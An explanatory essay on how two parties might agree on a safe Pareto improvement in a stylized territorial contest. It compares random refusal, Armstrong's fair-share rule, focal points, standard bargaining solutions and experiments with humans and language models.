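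In general, the acceptance probability must be lower than the proposer's gain from the fair SPI divided by its gain from the SPI it proposes. Both gains are the proposer's, so nobody has to compare one country's payoffs with the other's. In the desert, *p* cancels out, so Bobbesia doesn't need to forecast it either. The arrangement is still an SPI, because each country gets either the improvement or what it would have got anyway.

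The calculation is harder when the SPIs improve different outcomes, because Aliceland's gains then depend on its own forecast of war. Bobbesia would have to guess that forecast, and Aliceland could lie about it.

### Yudkowsky's lists and Armstrong's rule

Yudkowsky's 2013 post itself proposes something different from random refusal. Each player draws up a descending list of outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Every later entry is worse for both players and more tilted against the player who wrote the list. The players settle where their lists meet, and take the default if the lists don't meet. In the desert, the lists might look like this, with Aliceland's gain first:

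| Step | Bobbesia's list | Aliceland's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4*p*, 4*p* | 5*p*, 3*p* |
| 2 | 3.9*p*, 3.4*p* | 4.4*p*, 2.9*p* |
| 3 | 3.8*p*, 2.8*p* | 3.8*p*, 2.8*p* |

The countries meet at the third step, which they can carry out with a lottery over the SPIs and the default. Aliceland gets less than the 4*p* that Bobbesia would have granted it straight away, so it has no reason to exaggerate what it considers fair. Bobbesia does better than under random refusal.

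In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler rule, giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. Bobbesia thinks Aliceland should gain 4*p*, and Aliceland thinks Bobbesia should gain 3*p*, so the result is (4*p*, 3*p*). The countries could achieve this by adopting Aliceland's favourite SPI half of the time, the even SPI three eighths of the time and the default one eighth of the time. Bobbesia gains as much as it would by complying, but Aliceland no longer benefits from being greedy.

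It is unclear who first thought of random refusal. Another commenter on the same post described it with an example in which one player considers (12, 12) fair, the other considers (11, 13) fair, and the default is (8, 8). The gains over the default are the same as in the desert example, with the players swapped. The first player accepts the other's proposal 80% of the time, which gives the other exactly 12 on average and the first player 10.4. Yudkowsky gives a formula for the acceptance probability in *Ultimatum Game* (2016) and says he had suggested the idea in private discussion. The formula raises the ratio of the proposer's fair gain to its requested gain to the power 1.01, so that asking for more than the fair gain always slightly lowers the proposer's expected gain. For Aliceland's proposal, the probability is about 79.8%.

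| Bobbesia's response to Aliceland's proposal | Aliceland's average gain | Bobbesia's average gain | Chance that the default stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 5*p* | 3*p* | 0 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept just under 4 times in 5 | Just under 4*p* | About 2.4*p* | Just over 1/5 |
| Use the lists above | 3.8*p* | 2.8*p* | 0.175 |
| Use Armstrong's rule | 4*p* | 3*p* | 1/8 |

Armstrong's rule looks best for a country that wants to resist greed. Armstrong argued that no better result is possible if neither player may get more than the other thinks fair. The rule's weakness is that Aliceland loses nothing by understating Bobbesia's fair share, because Aliceland's gain depends only on what Bobbesia considers fair. One commenter worried about players who would do this out of spite.

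Yudkowsky's reply concerned a player who doesn't know whom it will meet. By claiming (5*p*, 3*p*), Aliceland loses nothing against a fair-minded Bobbesia and gains 5*p* against a compliant one, so a few compliant players are enough to make the greedy claim worthwhile for everyone. When two greedy players meet, Armstrong's rule gives them 3*p* each, although they could have had 4*p* each. (In the desert, 3*p* is also the least that either country gains from any efficient SPI without invasions. DiGiovanni and colleagues later showed that players have individual reasons to guarantee this minimum.) The penalties in Yudkowsky's lists are meant to deter greedy claims. Another commenter observed that players who can read each other's code perfectly could make the penalties tiny and end up very close to Armstrong's result.

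All these methods sometimes waste part of the available gain, and an earlier proof by Armstrong explains why. Under a few assumptions, any bargaining system that always produces an efficient outcome will reward liars in some situations. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), Armstrong refers to this proof and finds that default points don't remove the problem. Yudkowsky designed random refusal in response to the proof, to keep honesty worthwhile while giving up as little efficiency as he could.

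### The price of an honest disagreement

If Aliceland is just greedy and knows Bobbesia's policy, it proposes the even SPI and nothing is lost. Losses arise when Aliceland sincerely believes that (5*p*, 3*p*) is fair and proposes it anyway. They also depend on who makes the proposal. If Bobbesia proposes (4*p*, 4*p*), Aliceland considers Bobbesia greedy, because it thinks Bobbesia should gain only 3*p*. Aliceland accepts just under 3 times in 4, and each country gains about 3*p* on average. If a coin toss decides who proposes, Aliceland gains about 3.5*p* on average and Bobbesia about 2.7*p*.

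The more the countries disagree about what is fair, the more they lose. If each sincerely considers its own favourite fair, the responder accepts just under 3 times in 5. The proposer then gains about 3*p* on average and the responder about 1.8*p*, so if a coin toss decides who proposes, each country expects about 2.4*p*. That is better than the 1.875*p* from the random contest without a fallback, but either country could have had 3*p* by giving in. If Aliceland thinks its fair gain is 4.1*p* and Bobbesia thinks it is 4*p*, Bobbesia refuses Aliceland's proposal only about one time in 41.

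Economists have studied a similar choice in the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, often $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. According to the CORE Econ textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a self-interested responder would accept any offer, but almost half of the Kenyan farmers in one experiment refused an offer of 30% of the total. The table compares acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from another paper with the highest rates at which the proposer gains nothing by offering less than $5, assuming that $5 each is fair.

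| Offer to the responder | Highest rate that doesn't reward greed | Actual acceptance rate | Proposer's average take |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83.3% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55.6% | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers more harshly than random refusal requires. Yudkowsky suggests this may make sense when some responders are "doves", who accept low offers more often. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, and doves accept it with probability 90%. Offering $3 then earns the proposer an average of $4.90 from most responders and $6.30 from doves. If more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than by offering $5. Players who follow Oesterheld and Conitzer's compliant instruction would have the same effect on the choice of SPIs. If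 a quarter of Bobbesias always complied and Aliceland couldn't tell which, the others would have to accept Aliceland's favourite SPI less than about 73% of the time to make greed unprofitable.

In the ultimatum game, the rules determine who proposes, and a responder who gives in may get almost nothing. In the desert, either country can make a demand, and a country that gives in still gets three fifths of the best possible gain. Giving in to a greedy demand therefore sacrifices less in the desert than in the ultimatum game, and refusing may lead to war.

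### Dice and threats

Random refusal works only if the responder is bound by the draw. If the draw comes up "refuse", Bobbesia would still rather take its 3*p*, and an Aliceland that expects this can safely be greedy. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post about Yudkowsky's idea, describes how the blogger tried it at work before a performance review. The blogger told the boss that the chance of staying with the company was 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the blogger rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll, although the blogger had offered a way to make it checkable. Two parliaments would need a binding random draw that both could inspect.

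The proposer also has to know the policy before committing to an offer. One commenter on the post pointed out that a refusal policy can't influence a proposer who has already locked in a low offer. The stubborn scheduling program poses the same problem because it asks for its owner's favourite slot whatever the other program contains.

People also disagree about whether refusing is itself a threat. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), another forum post, notes that many people who recommend refusing unfair offers also recommend never giving in to threats. A proposer who raises its offer to avoid a refusal seems to be giving in to one. Some commenters replied that a refusal is a threat only when the responder wants more than its fair share.

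We can't make that distinction from the arithmetic of random refusal. Bobbesia could declare that (3*p*, 5*p*) is fair and accept the even SPI only just under 3 times in 4, and Aliceland would then do slightly better by conceding. Aliceland can defend itself by applying the same rule in reverse, granting Bobbesia's demand just under 4 times in 5, so that Bobbesia gains less than the 4*p* it could have had from the even SPI. Both countries would be following the method correctly and disagreeing only about what is fair. Rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change that player's behaviour, so the payoffs alone don't define an even split. Yudkowsky's 2013 post therefore takes the fair outcome as given and calls it "magical".

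## Pick an improvement that stands out

Players who can't agree on what is fair may still settle on the same SPI if one stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of agreement in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 without communicating and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random picks would match one time in a hundred, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. Such a number is a focal point, an option that people pick because it stands out and they expect others to pick it too.

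Schelling thought that focal points also help players who want different things. In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) retell his example of two army commanders who would both rather halt than fight. A river or ridge may be the obvious place to stop, even if it leaves one side with less land. Schelling argued that the commander with less land should accept that line, because each expects the other to stop there. He also thought that focal points would matter in open negotiations with a deadline. At the last moment nobody has time to reply, so the players must again guess what the other will do. If both know what outcome those guesses would lead to, neither should accept a worse one earlier.

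In the desert, the parliaments have to name the same SPI, or they are left with the default. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that players in a symmetric game would choose a symmetric SPI. The armed contest is symmetric because both countries face the same choices and payoffs. If the parliaments can replace war with either an even outcome or annexation by one country, the even outcome is the natural choice.

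### How far symmetry narrows the choice

Symmetry is enough to choose an SPI only if it leaves a single efficient one. In the Demand Game, it leaves nearly that. War is the only outcome that the countries can safely improve, and it treats them alike, so a symmetric replacement must give both the same payoff. The most they can both get is 1, either from a peaceful outcome worth 1 to each or from a fair coin toss over who annexes the desert. Neither country has a reason to prefer one of these to the other, but the parliaments still have to name the same one.

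The choice is wider when players can also improve outcomes in which one of them wins. In the earlier version of Chicken, where the players can share a total of 8, a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5 by default, and the other gets 1. If the players may replace each outcome separately, they could change this to 5 and 3, 6 and 2, or 7 and 1. All three are symmetric as long as the same rule applies when the roles are reversed. Players who each expect to win would agree on 7 and 1. If both think player 1 will probably win, they disagree, because player 1 wants 7 and 1 while player 2 wants 5 and 3.

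A symmetric SPI still stands out after the moves are relabelled, because new names don't change the payoffs. Other focal points are less robust. If Aliceland and Bobbesia each list their own favourite SPI first in their drafts, the rule "pick the first option" leads their parliaments to different SPIs.

Rescaling needs more care because it can hide the symmetry. Multiplying all of Aliceland's payoffs by 10 turns the even outcome into (10, 1). A parliament looking for equal numbers would then prefer a lottery worth about 1.8 to each country, which in the old units gives Aliceland 0.18 and Bobbesia 1.82. To find the symmetry again, the parliaments can swap the countries' roles and check whether some rescaling turns the game back into itself. In the desert only one rescaling does, and it leads back to the even outcome.

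People don't always look for symmetry in this way. In experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran around 1980, two players divided 100 points, each point being a 1% chance of winning the player's own prize. If they failed to agree in time, both got nothing. A larger prize only rescales a player's payoffs, so 50 points each is the symmetric split whatever the prizes are. Players often agreed on that split when each knew only their own prize, but when they knew both prizes, they often equalized their expected winnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, that would mean 20 points for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other.

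### When the countries' positions differ

Suppose war were worse for Aliceland, so that the payoffs from war are −5 for Aliceland and −3 for Bobbesia. The parliaments could still aim for equal outcomes, which means (1, 1), or they could aim for equal gains over war, which means (0, 2). The second option gives Bobbesia the desert and leaves each country 5 better off than war would. Both principles sound natural, but Aliceland would prefer the first and Bobbesia the second. Aharon and colleagues point out that a game has no unique focal point if different options stand out to different players.

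Geography, precedent or past contributions may still suggest an answer, but an equal split also stands out. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested this in 1992 by dealing four cards to each of two players. Only a full set of four aces was worth anything, £10, so the players had to pool their cards. Each player demanded a sum and received it only if the two demands totalled at most £10. When each player held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one player held three aces and the other held one, about half of each group still demanded £5. A third of the players with one ace demanded £2.50, but only 12% of those with three aces demanded the matching £7.50. Another 24% of the players with three aces demanded £6, which left them with nothing if the other player demanded half.

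When several standards are plausible, a party may gain by arguing that its favourite is the natural one. In Roth and Murnighan's 1982 version of the lottery experiment, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings only when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. That player benefits from the move, which fits the idea that people argue for the standard that favours them.

Being the only one to speak also helps. Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game in which both players earned nothing unless they coordinated, and each of the two ways of coordinating gave 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. The players reached player 1's favourite agreement 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when player 1 moved first, even though player 2 couldn't see the move, and to 96% when player 1 could send one non-binding message.

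However, both parliaments can talk, so each can try to influence which improvement stands out. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the extra unarmed move lets only Aliceland annex the desert after a clash. Aliceland could argue that this makes its own annexation the obvious replacement for war, and Bobbesia could reply that the armed contest itself is symmetric. The review by Isoni and colleagues lists such self-serving attempts to steer the choice as a topic for future research.

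The players lose nothing by arguing before the instructions are final, but they can lose a lot by insisting. If Bobbesia plans to name the even SPI, the calculation is the same as for random refusal, and Aliceland should hold out for its favourite only if it thinks the chance that Bobbesia will give way is above 80%.

### Letters and discs

Even a small conflict of interest can weaken a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had players choose between options called X and Y, with the best payoffs going to pairs who chose the same one. When either match paid $5 to each player, 76% chose X, so two randomly paired players would match 64% of the time. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that one player earned more from matching on X and the other from matching on Y. With payoffs of $5.10 and $5, the expected match rate fell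 to 38%, below the 50% that coin tosses would produce. It was 46% with $6 and $5, and 47% with $10 and $5.

When the payoffs differed by only ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. Many of them apparently expected their partner to try for the extra ten cents, so they chose their partner's favourite. When the difference was larger, most players on both sides chose their own favourite. Crawford and colleagues explain these failures to coordinate with level-k reasoning, in which a player guesses what a less sophisticated player would do and picks the best reply. In their model, players use labels only to break ties.

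Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) found in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* that cues keep more of their influence when the task looks like bargaining. Their players saw a grid with a base for each player and some discs worth money. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. Otherwise, they kept what they had claimed. In some games, each of the two discs was closer to one of the bases, and in neutral games both were equally far from both bases.

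The table shows what percentage of the available money the players could expect to earn. It also shows each game's concession ratio, with no agreement as the default.

| Values of the two discs | Concession ratio | Expected earnings, close discs | Expected earnings, neutral discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 0.83 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 0.38 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
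| 10 and 1 | 0.10 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Closeness made a statistically significant difference with discs worth 6 and 5 or 8 and 3, but not with discs worth 10 and 1.

At payoffs of 6 and 5, which both experiments included, the players with letters matched 46% of the time, while the players with close discs could expect 65% of the money. A likely reason is that nothing about the letter X suggests who should get the extra dollar, whereas a disc near a player's base seems to belong to that player. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, also note that players in the disc games claim specific objects, as people do in real bargaining. Conflict weakened focal points in both experiments. In the disc games, players with the same closeness cue could expect 84% of the available money when the discs were equal, but 65% when they differed by one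 unit.

Parliaments that each write the name of an SPI into an instruction are in much the same position as the players with letters. They would probably do better to describe the SPIs using things already linked to each side, such as the oil wells nearest each border.

How much such a cue helps should depend on the stakes. The concession ratio is 0.6 in the desert and averages 0.46 for altered payoffs in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games. Both figures lie between the ratios of the two unequal games in which closeness helped. The average for token games, 0.15, is close to the ratio of the game in which the cue had almost no effect. The comparison is rough because the players in the experiment were strangers who couldn't talk.

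The disc results also give reason to doubt that representatives play isomorphic games alike. People played the close and neutral games differently, even though the payoffs are the same and only the positions of the discs differ. Suppose the commissions would have avoided war by respecting a ridge in the desert, but the new instructions replace the map with abstract moves. The commissions might then clash more often, and a country that would have won the desert and got 2 might get only 1. So with human representatives, the parliaments have good reason to keep the context in the new instructions, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest.

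### What later experiments add

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the letter games with payoffs divided by ten and with payoffs tripled. Higher stakes made players choose the salient label more often when their interests coincided, but not when their interests conflicted. The high stakes of war may therefore not be enough to make two parliaments follow a cue that favours one of them.

Hiding the payoffs doesn't help players coordinate much either. Isoni and colleagues expected players to follow cues more readily if they didn't know whether their interests conflicted. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players in open conflict, and possibly worse. When neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom, closeness helped more, though still less than it did without conflict. So countries that can't tell which SPI they prefer may not follow the obvious cue.

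Unequal gains hinder coordination less than conflicting preferences do. In what Isoni, Sugden and Zheng call the pizza night game, both ways of coordinating give the larger payoff to the same player. People coordinated better in this game than in games where each player had a different favourite, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. An SPI that helps one country far more than the other could still be focal if neither country prefers a different SPI.

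The best support for Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestion comes from experiments that include an option with equal payoffs. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) let players match on (10, 9), (9, 10) or (9, 9), and 69% chose (9, 9). When the third option was (9, 8), only 5.6% chose it. It was just as distinctive as (9, 9), so equality probably made the difference. Even with 69% choosing (9, 9), two randomly paired players would both choose it only 48% of the time.

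Jackson and Xing (2014) found that the option most players choose could also depend on culture. Players had three options, one favouring each player and one giving both the same middling payoff. Most often, they chose the even option when no label stood out. When the experimenters highlighted an unequal option, participants from India chose it more often than participants from the United States. The Americans responded more strongly when the experimenters highlighted the even option.

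Open bargaining seems to make equality matter more and other cues matter less. In a 2014 experiment by the team that designed the disc games, players could see each other's claims and revise them for 90 seconds. They rarely left money unclaimed, and among the agreements that used all of it, they tended to choose the least unequal. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when several agreements were equally good on both counts, and then they influenced who got the larger share. Schelling had expected such cues to have more influence in open bargaining than they did here. Since the parliaments can negotiate openly, an efficient SPI that divides the gains evenly has a better chance of being chosen than the silent experiments suggest.

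In the disc games of *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), though, between 35% and 63% of players, depending on the game, claimed everything, as a purely self-interested player would have. Most of the others claimed their share of one of the least unequal efficient divisions. Players again preferred near discs to far ones, but some players favoured by the layout didn't take the advantage.

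### Language models with conflicting interests

The same option often stands out to copies of one language model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), copies gave matching answers 72% of the time when they were trying to match, compared with 31% for people. The copies were comparatively weak at giving different answers when the task required it. Two parliaments with the same AI adviser might therefore easily settle on a shared label, but they might also both demand or both comply when one needs to demand and the other to comply.

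Results are less uniform when the players' interests conflict. For *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play one round against each other without communicating. In one kind of game, both copies wanted to match but preferred different matches. The researchers rotated the names of the moves so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like coordination. They scored the random equilibrium as 0, the best joint result as 1 and the worst as −1. GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in this game, while the small model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, so the stronger models may have used the numbering as a cue, but the experiment doesn't establish how they coordinated.

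Aharon and colleagues tested models on a version of the disc game in which both players lost 20% of a disc's value if they contested it. They paired the models' choices with choices that university students had made in an earlier study. GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player, and it earned 28.5 on average while the students earned 32.0. When the researchers prompted the model to be greedy, its average fell to 27.3. Longer reasoning didn't improve the results. Because the students had already made their choices, they couldn't give way to a greedy model or punish it, so the experiment can't show whether greed would earn more against someone who expects it.

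### When a focal choice is enough

A focal choice is most likely to work when the default contest is symmetric, only one symmetric SPI is efficient, and the parliaments can talk before they commit. Past dealings may also help. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* reports that prior interaction alone makes people more likely to ask what would be best for the pair.

The parliaments can check for a focal point before they draft their instructions. Each could ask a group of its own members, individually, which SPI they expect the other parliament to name. The chance that one person from each group gives the same answer measures how strong the focal point is. With only the two lopsided SPIs available, parliaments that randomize as in the earlier equilibrium match 47% of the time, so a cue helps only if it produces matches more often than that.

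The parliaments have no focal point if each group expects its own country's favourite, or if each side cites a different principle and neither gives way. A parliament is choosing its principle by the result if it argues for equal gains when war would hurt the other country more, and for equal outcomes when war would hurt its own country more.

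## Apply a standard bargaining rule

A parliament can't pick its principle to suit the result if it must commit to the principle before it knows which SPIs exist. Economists have proposed several principles it could use. Each is a rule for choosing one option, given two players' options and their disagreement point. When the options are SPIs, the disagreement point is the default.

A standard bargaining rule represents each SPI as a pair of gains (g₁, g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the average amounts by which players 1 and 2 do better than under the default. The default is (0, 0), and no SPI gives either player a negative gain.

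### Four rules and one example

Suppose a game has three SPIs, with gains of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 5), and the players can also draw lots among these SPIs and the default. Let b₁ and b₂ be the most each player could gain, here 10 and 5. The four best-known bargaining rules each pick a different option.

| Rule | What it picks | Gains in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest g₁ + g₂ | 10, 0 |
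| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The efficient option at which g₁/b₁ = g₂/b₂ | 5.71, 2.86 |
| Nash | The largest g₁ × g₂ | 5, 3.33 |
| Egalitarian | The efficient option with the largest min(g₁, g₂) | 4, 4 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky options are lotteries between (4, 4) and (10, 0). The gains on the line joining those points satisfy g₂ = (20 − 2g₁)/3, so their product is largest when g₁ is 5.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the product rule from four assumptions. The chosen option must be efficient, it must give the players equal payoffs if their positions are identical, and it must not depend on the units of either player's payoffs. It must also stay the same if the players lose options they wouldn't have chosen (independence of irrelevant alternatives). If every option worth more than 6 to player 1 disappeared from the example, Nash's rule would still pick (5, 3.33). The Kalai–Smorodinsky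 rule would move to (4.44, 3.70), because b₁ would fall from 10 to 6.

In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti calls independence controversial and derives Nash's rule by replacing it with a principle of justice. This principle rejects an option if another would be better for both players, possibly after they swap gains.

The case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that a player shouldn't end up worse off because better options for that player become available. Suppose the players discover another SPI, with gains of (10, 2). Player 2 can now get more than before whenever player 1 gains more than 4, and b₁ and b₂ haven't changed. But Nash's rule now picks (8, 2.67), so player 2 loses 0.67 and would have done better to keep the discovery secret. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (6.4, 3.2), which is better for both players than its earlier choice. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash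 and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, among rules that meet Nash's other assumptions, only Nash's is independent and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic in this sense, so no such rule has both properties.

The egalitarian rule does have both, but its choice depends on the units of the players' payoffs. Under this rule, new options also never make either player worse off. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as having this property too, but the example contradicts that. If the options worth more than 6 to player 1 came back, player 2 would get 2.86 instead of 3.70 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

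The utilitarian rule counts a unit of gain the same whoever receives it. People who had an equal chance of ending up as either player would choose it, because it gives them the highest average gain. In the example, though, player 2 gains nothing, so they have no reason to sign unless player 1 compensates them for signing.

Another option is the equal-loss rule, which makes both players fall short of their best possible gain by the same amount. In the example it picks (7, 2). *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on fairness in machine learning, includes this rule in its comparison. Peitler (2023) defends relative utilitarianism, which maximizes the sum of the players' gains after putting them on a common scale, for instance as fractions of b₁ and b₂. On that scale it picks (4, 4). Peitler objects that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't choose as a rational individual would.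 Nash's rule ranks a lottery with a 5/6 chance of (4, 4) and a 1/6 chance of (10, 0) above getting either outcome for certain, but a person who maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes.

In the original desert, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all pick the even SPI, while the utilitarian rule ranks all efficient replacements for war equally because they have the same total payoff. The rules give different results in the version where war is worse for Aliceland, with payoffs of (−5, −3). If *p* is the probability of war, the gains then run from (7*p*, 3*p*) if Aliceland annexes the desert, through (6*p*, 4*p*) for the even outcome, to (5*p*, 5*p*) if Bobbesia annexes it. The Nash and egalitarian rules give the desert to Bobbesia. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the even outcome with probability 5/6 and annexation by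 Bobbesia with probability 1/6. The parliaments could therefore still disagree about which rule to use.

### What the rules need to know

The players need probabilities to calculate g₁ and g₂, because each is an average over everything that might have happened by default. SPIs were meant to make those probabilities unnecessary.

A bargaining rule can sometimes pick an SPI without estimates of how likely war is. In the desert example, every SPI improves only on war, so each country's expected gain from an SPI is its own estimate of *p*, the chance of war, times a known number. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules ignore the units of each player's gains, so they pick the same SPI whatever the two estimates are. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules depend on the estimates when these differ. If Aliceland puts the chance of war at 1/16 and Bobbesia puts it at 1/4, Bobbesia multiplies its gains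 by a number four times as large. The egalitarian rule then gives the desert to Aliceland after a clash, to make up for its smaller expected gains, and the utilitarian rule gives it to Bobbesia.

When SPIs improve different outcomes, all four rules require forecasts. In the earlier case, one SPI raises each country's payoff from war by 4, and another raises each country's payoff from every peaceful outcome by 0.5. If the countries can adopt only one, and their two estimates are the same as before, then under Nash's rule they would draw lots, with a 77% chance of choosing Bobbesia's preferred SPI, the one that softens war. If Aliceland pretended to think war impossible, that chance would fall to 20%. So a country can still gain by lying about its forecasts, even under a rule that both sides accept.

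The egalitarian and utilitarian rules also require the players to compare their payoffs, which the Demand Game doesn't allow. Tripling all of player 2's payoffs in the main example doesn't change player 2's preferences, but it moves the egalitarian choice from (4, 4) to (6.67, 2.22) and the utilitarian choice from (10, 0) to (4, 4), measured in the original units. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices don't change. If the payoffs are sums of money, the players have a common unit, though they may still disagree about whether a dollar matters equally to both.

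### The largest guaranteed improvement

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a criterion that needs no probabilities. The players choose the SPI whose smallest improvement to any player's payoff in any default outcome is largest. In symbols, they choose the SPI that maximizes the minimum of uᵢˢ(a) − uᵢ(a) over all players *i* and default outcomes *a*, where uᵢ(a) is player *i*'s default payoff and uᵢˢ(a) is the payoff that replaces it under the SPI.

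For example, in the version of Chicken with a Concede move, the players can share a total of 8, and every default outcome except a clash has a total of 6. They can therefore add at most 2 to those outcomes, so the most they can guarantee both players is a gain of 1 each. In the token games that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study, only one SPI achieves this, and it adds 1 to every payoff. A player gains 1 whether they are sure of winning or sure of losing. Under the SPI that turns each payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, a player who was going to win anyway gains nothing.

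The guarantee comes with a lower average gain. Adding 1 to every payoff raises the payoff from a clash only from −9 to −8, while the other SPI raises it to −2. If all four outcomes are equally likely, each player gains 1 on average instead of 2.5. In the symmetric equilibrium, clashes are rare, so the average gains are much closer, at 1 and about 1.17.

As stated, the criterion can't choose among the SPIs in the desert example. The three peaceful outcomes are already efficient, so the smallest improvement is zero for every SPI, and even for doing nothing. A natural fix is to break ties by comparing the next smallest improvement, and so on. Every SPI has the same zeros for the peaceful outcomes, so the comparison depends on what each SPI gives the countries when war would have happened. The even SPI is chosen because it gives both countries 4, while each lopsided SPI gives one country only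 3.

This still requires comparing payoffs between the countries. If all of Aliceland's payoffs were doubled, the repaired criterion would give the desert to Bobbesia. The countries could instead measure each country's improvement in an outcome as a fraction of the most it could gain in that outcome, which applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky idea to single outcomes. They would then choose the even SPI whatever units the payoffs were in, without having to estimate how likely war is. But this gives unlikely outcomes the same weight as likely ones, which players with some idea of the odds may not want.

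Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that for token games, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can handle this criterion efficiently, even with transfers or burning. Occasionally no SPI is best, and the players can get ever closer to the optimum but never reach it.

### When the parties bring different rules

All of this assumes that both players use the same rule. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" when people differ over which principle to use to choose among mutually beneficial outcomes. In their smallest example, two people want to attend a concert together. They get (4, 1) if both go to Bach, (2, 2) if both go to Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to different concerts. A utilitarian picks Bach, an egalitarian picks Stravinsky, and Nash's rule selects a coin toss between the two. (They apply the utilitarian and egalitarian rules to payoffs, which equal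 gains here because failure is worth 0.) In a symmetric game, a fair coin toss between the two players' favourites satisfies every impartial rule.

The experiments concern AI agents that different companies train separately and then deploy against each other. In one environment, two agents move around a grid that contains two coins. The agents can collect the first coin only by stepping on it together, which benefits one agent more than the other. The second coin is for whichever agent has the matching colour. Always collecting the shared coin gives the highest total payoff, but an agent that cares about inequality will want the disadvantaged agent to take its own coin sometimes.

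Stastny and colleagues trained each agent to cooperate according to one of two rules, utilitarian or inequality-averse, and to punish partners that defected. They then paired agents from separate training runs and scored each pair from 0, for no cooperation, to 1, for the best result by either rule's standard. Pairs of utilitarian agents averaged 0.82, while mixed pairs averaged 0.12. Some agents treated cooperation under the other rule as defection and punished it.

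Stastny and colleagues also built flexible agents, which each have a set of several rules. If such an agent detects that its partner is following a different rule, it picks again at random from its set instead of punishing. A utilitarian agent paired with a flexible one scored 0.69. In the repeated concert game, pairs failed to coordinate only if their sets had no rule in common. But a flexible agent ends up following whatever rule a stubborn partner insists on, so it risks being exploited, like a parliament that complies with any SPI.

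The following argument, adapted from theirs, limits what the players can get if each insists on the rule that favours it. Suppose each rule is an equilibrium when both players follow it. Player 1 then can't get more than player 2's rule would give it, because otherwise player 1 would gain by deviating when both follow player 2's rule. The same holds for player 2. In the main example, if player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is egalitarian, they get at most (4, 0). If player 1 favours Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 favours Nash, they get at most (5, 2.86), which is only slightly worse than the result of either rule. Armstrong's suggestion to give each player what the other considers its fair share leads to the same payoffs.

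Stubborn players may get far less than this limit, as the score of 0.12 suggests. Parliaments choosing an SPI would still get the default, whereas agents that punished each other in the coin game could end up with no coins.

Today's language models may avoid some normative disagreement by habit. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over resources that they needed for different projects, and both asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds. In 48.8% of those rounds, the result was suboptimal because an unequal division would have served the projects better. That rate alone doesn't prove that equal requests caused the losses, since unequal requests can fail too, but it does show that a shared habit of splitting things equally doesn't guarantee an efficient agreement. For SPIs, models with this habit would also still have to decide whether to equalize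 payoffs, gains or fractions of the best possible gain.

### Bargaining over the rule

Players who fully know each other's payoffs can still disagree about which bargaining rule to use. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one side considers Nash's rule fair and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The players could treat the choice of rule as another bargaining problem, and van Damme (1986) devised a procedure for this in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*.

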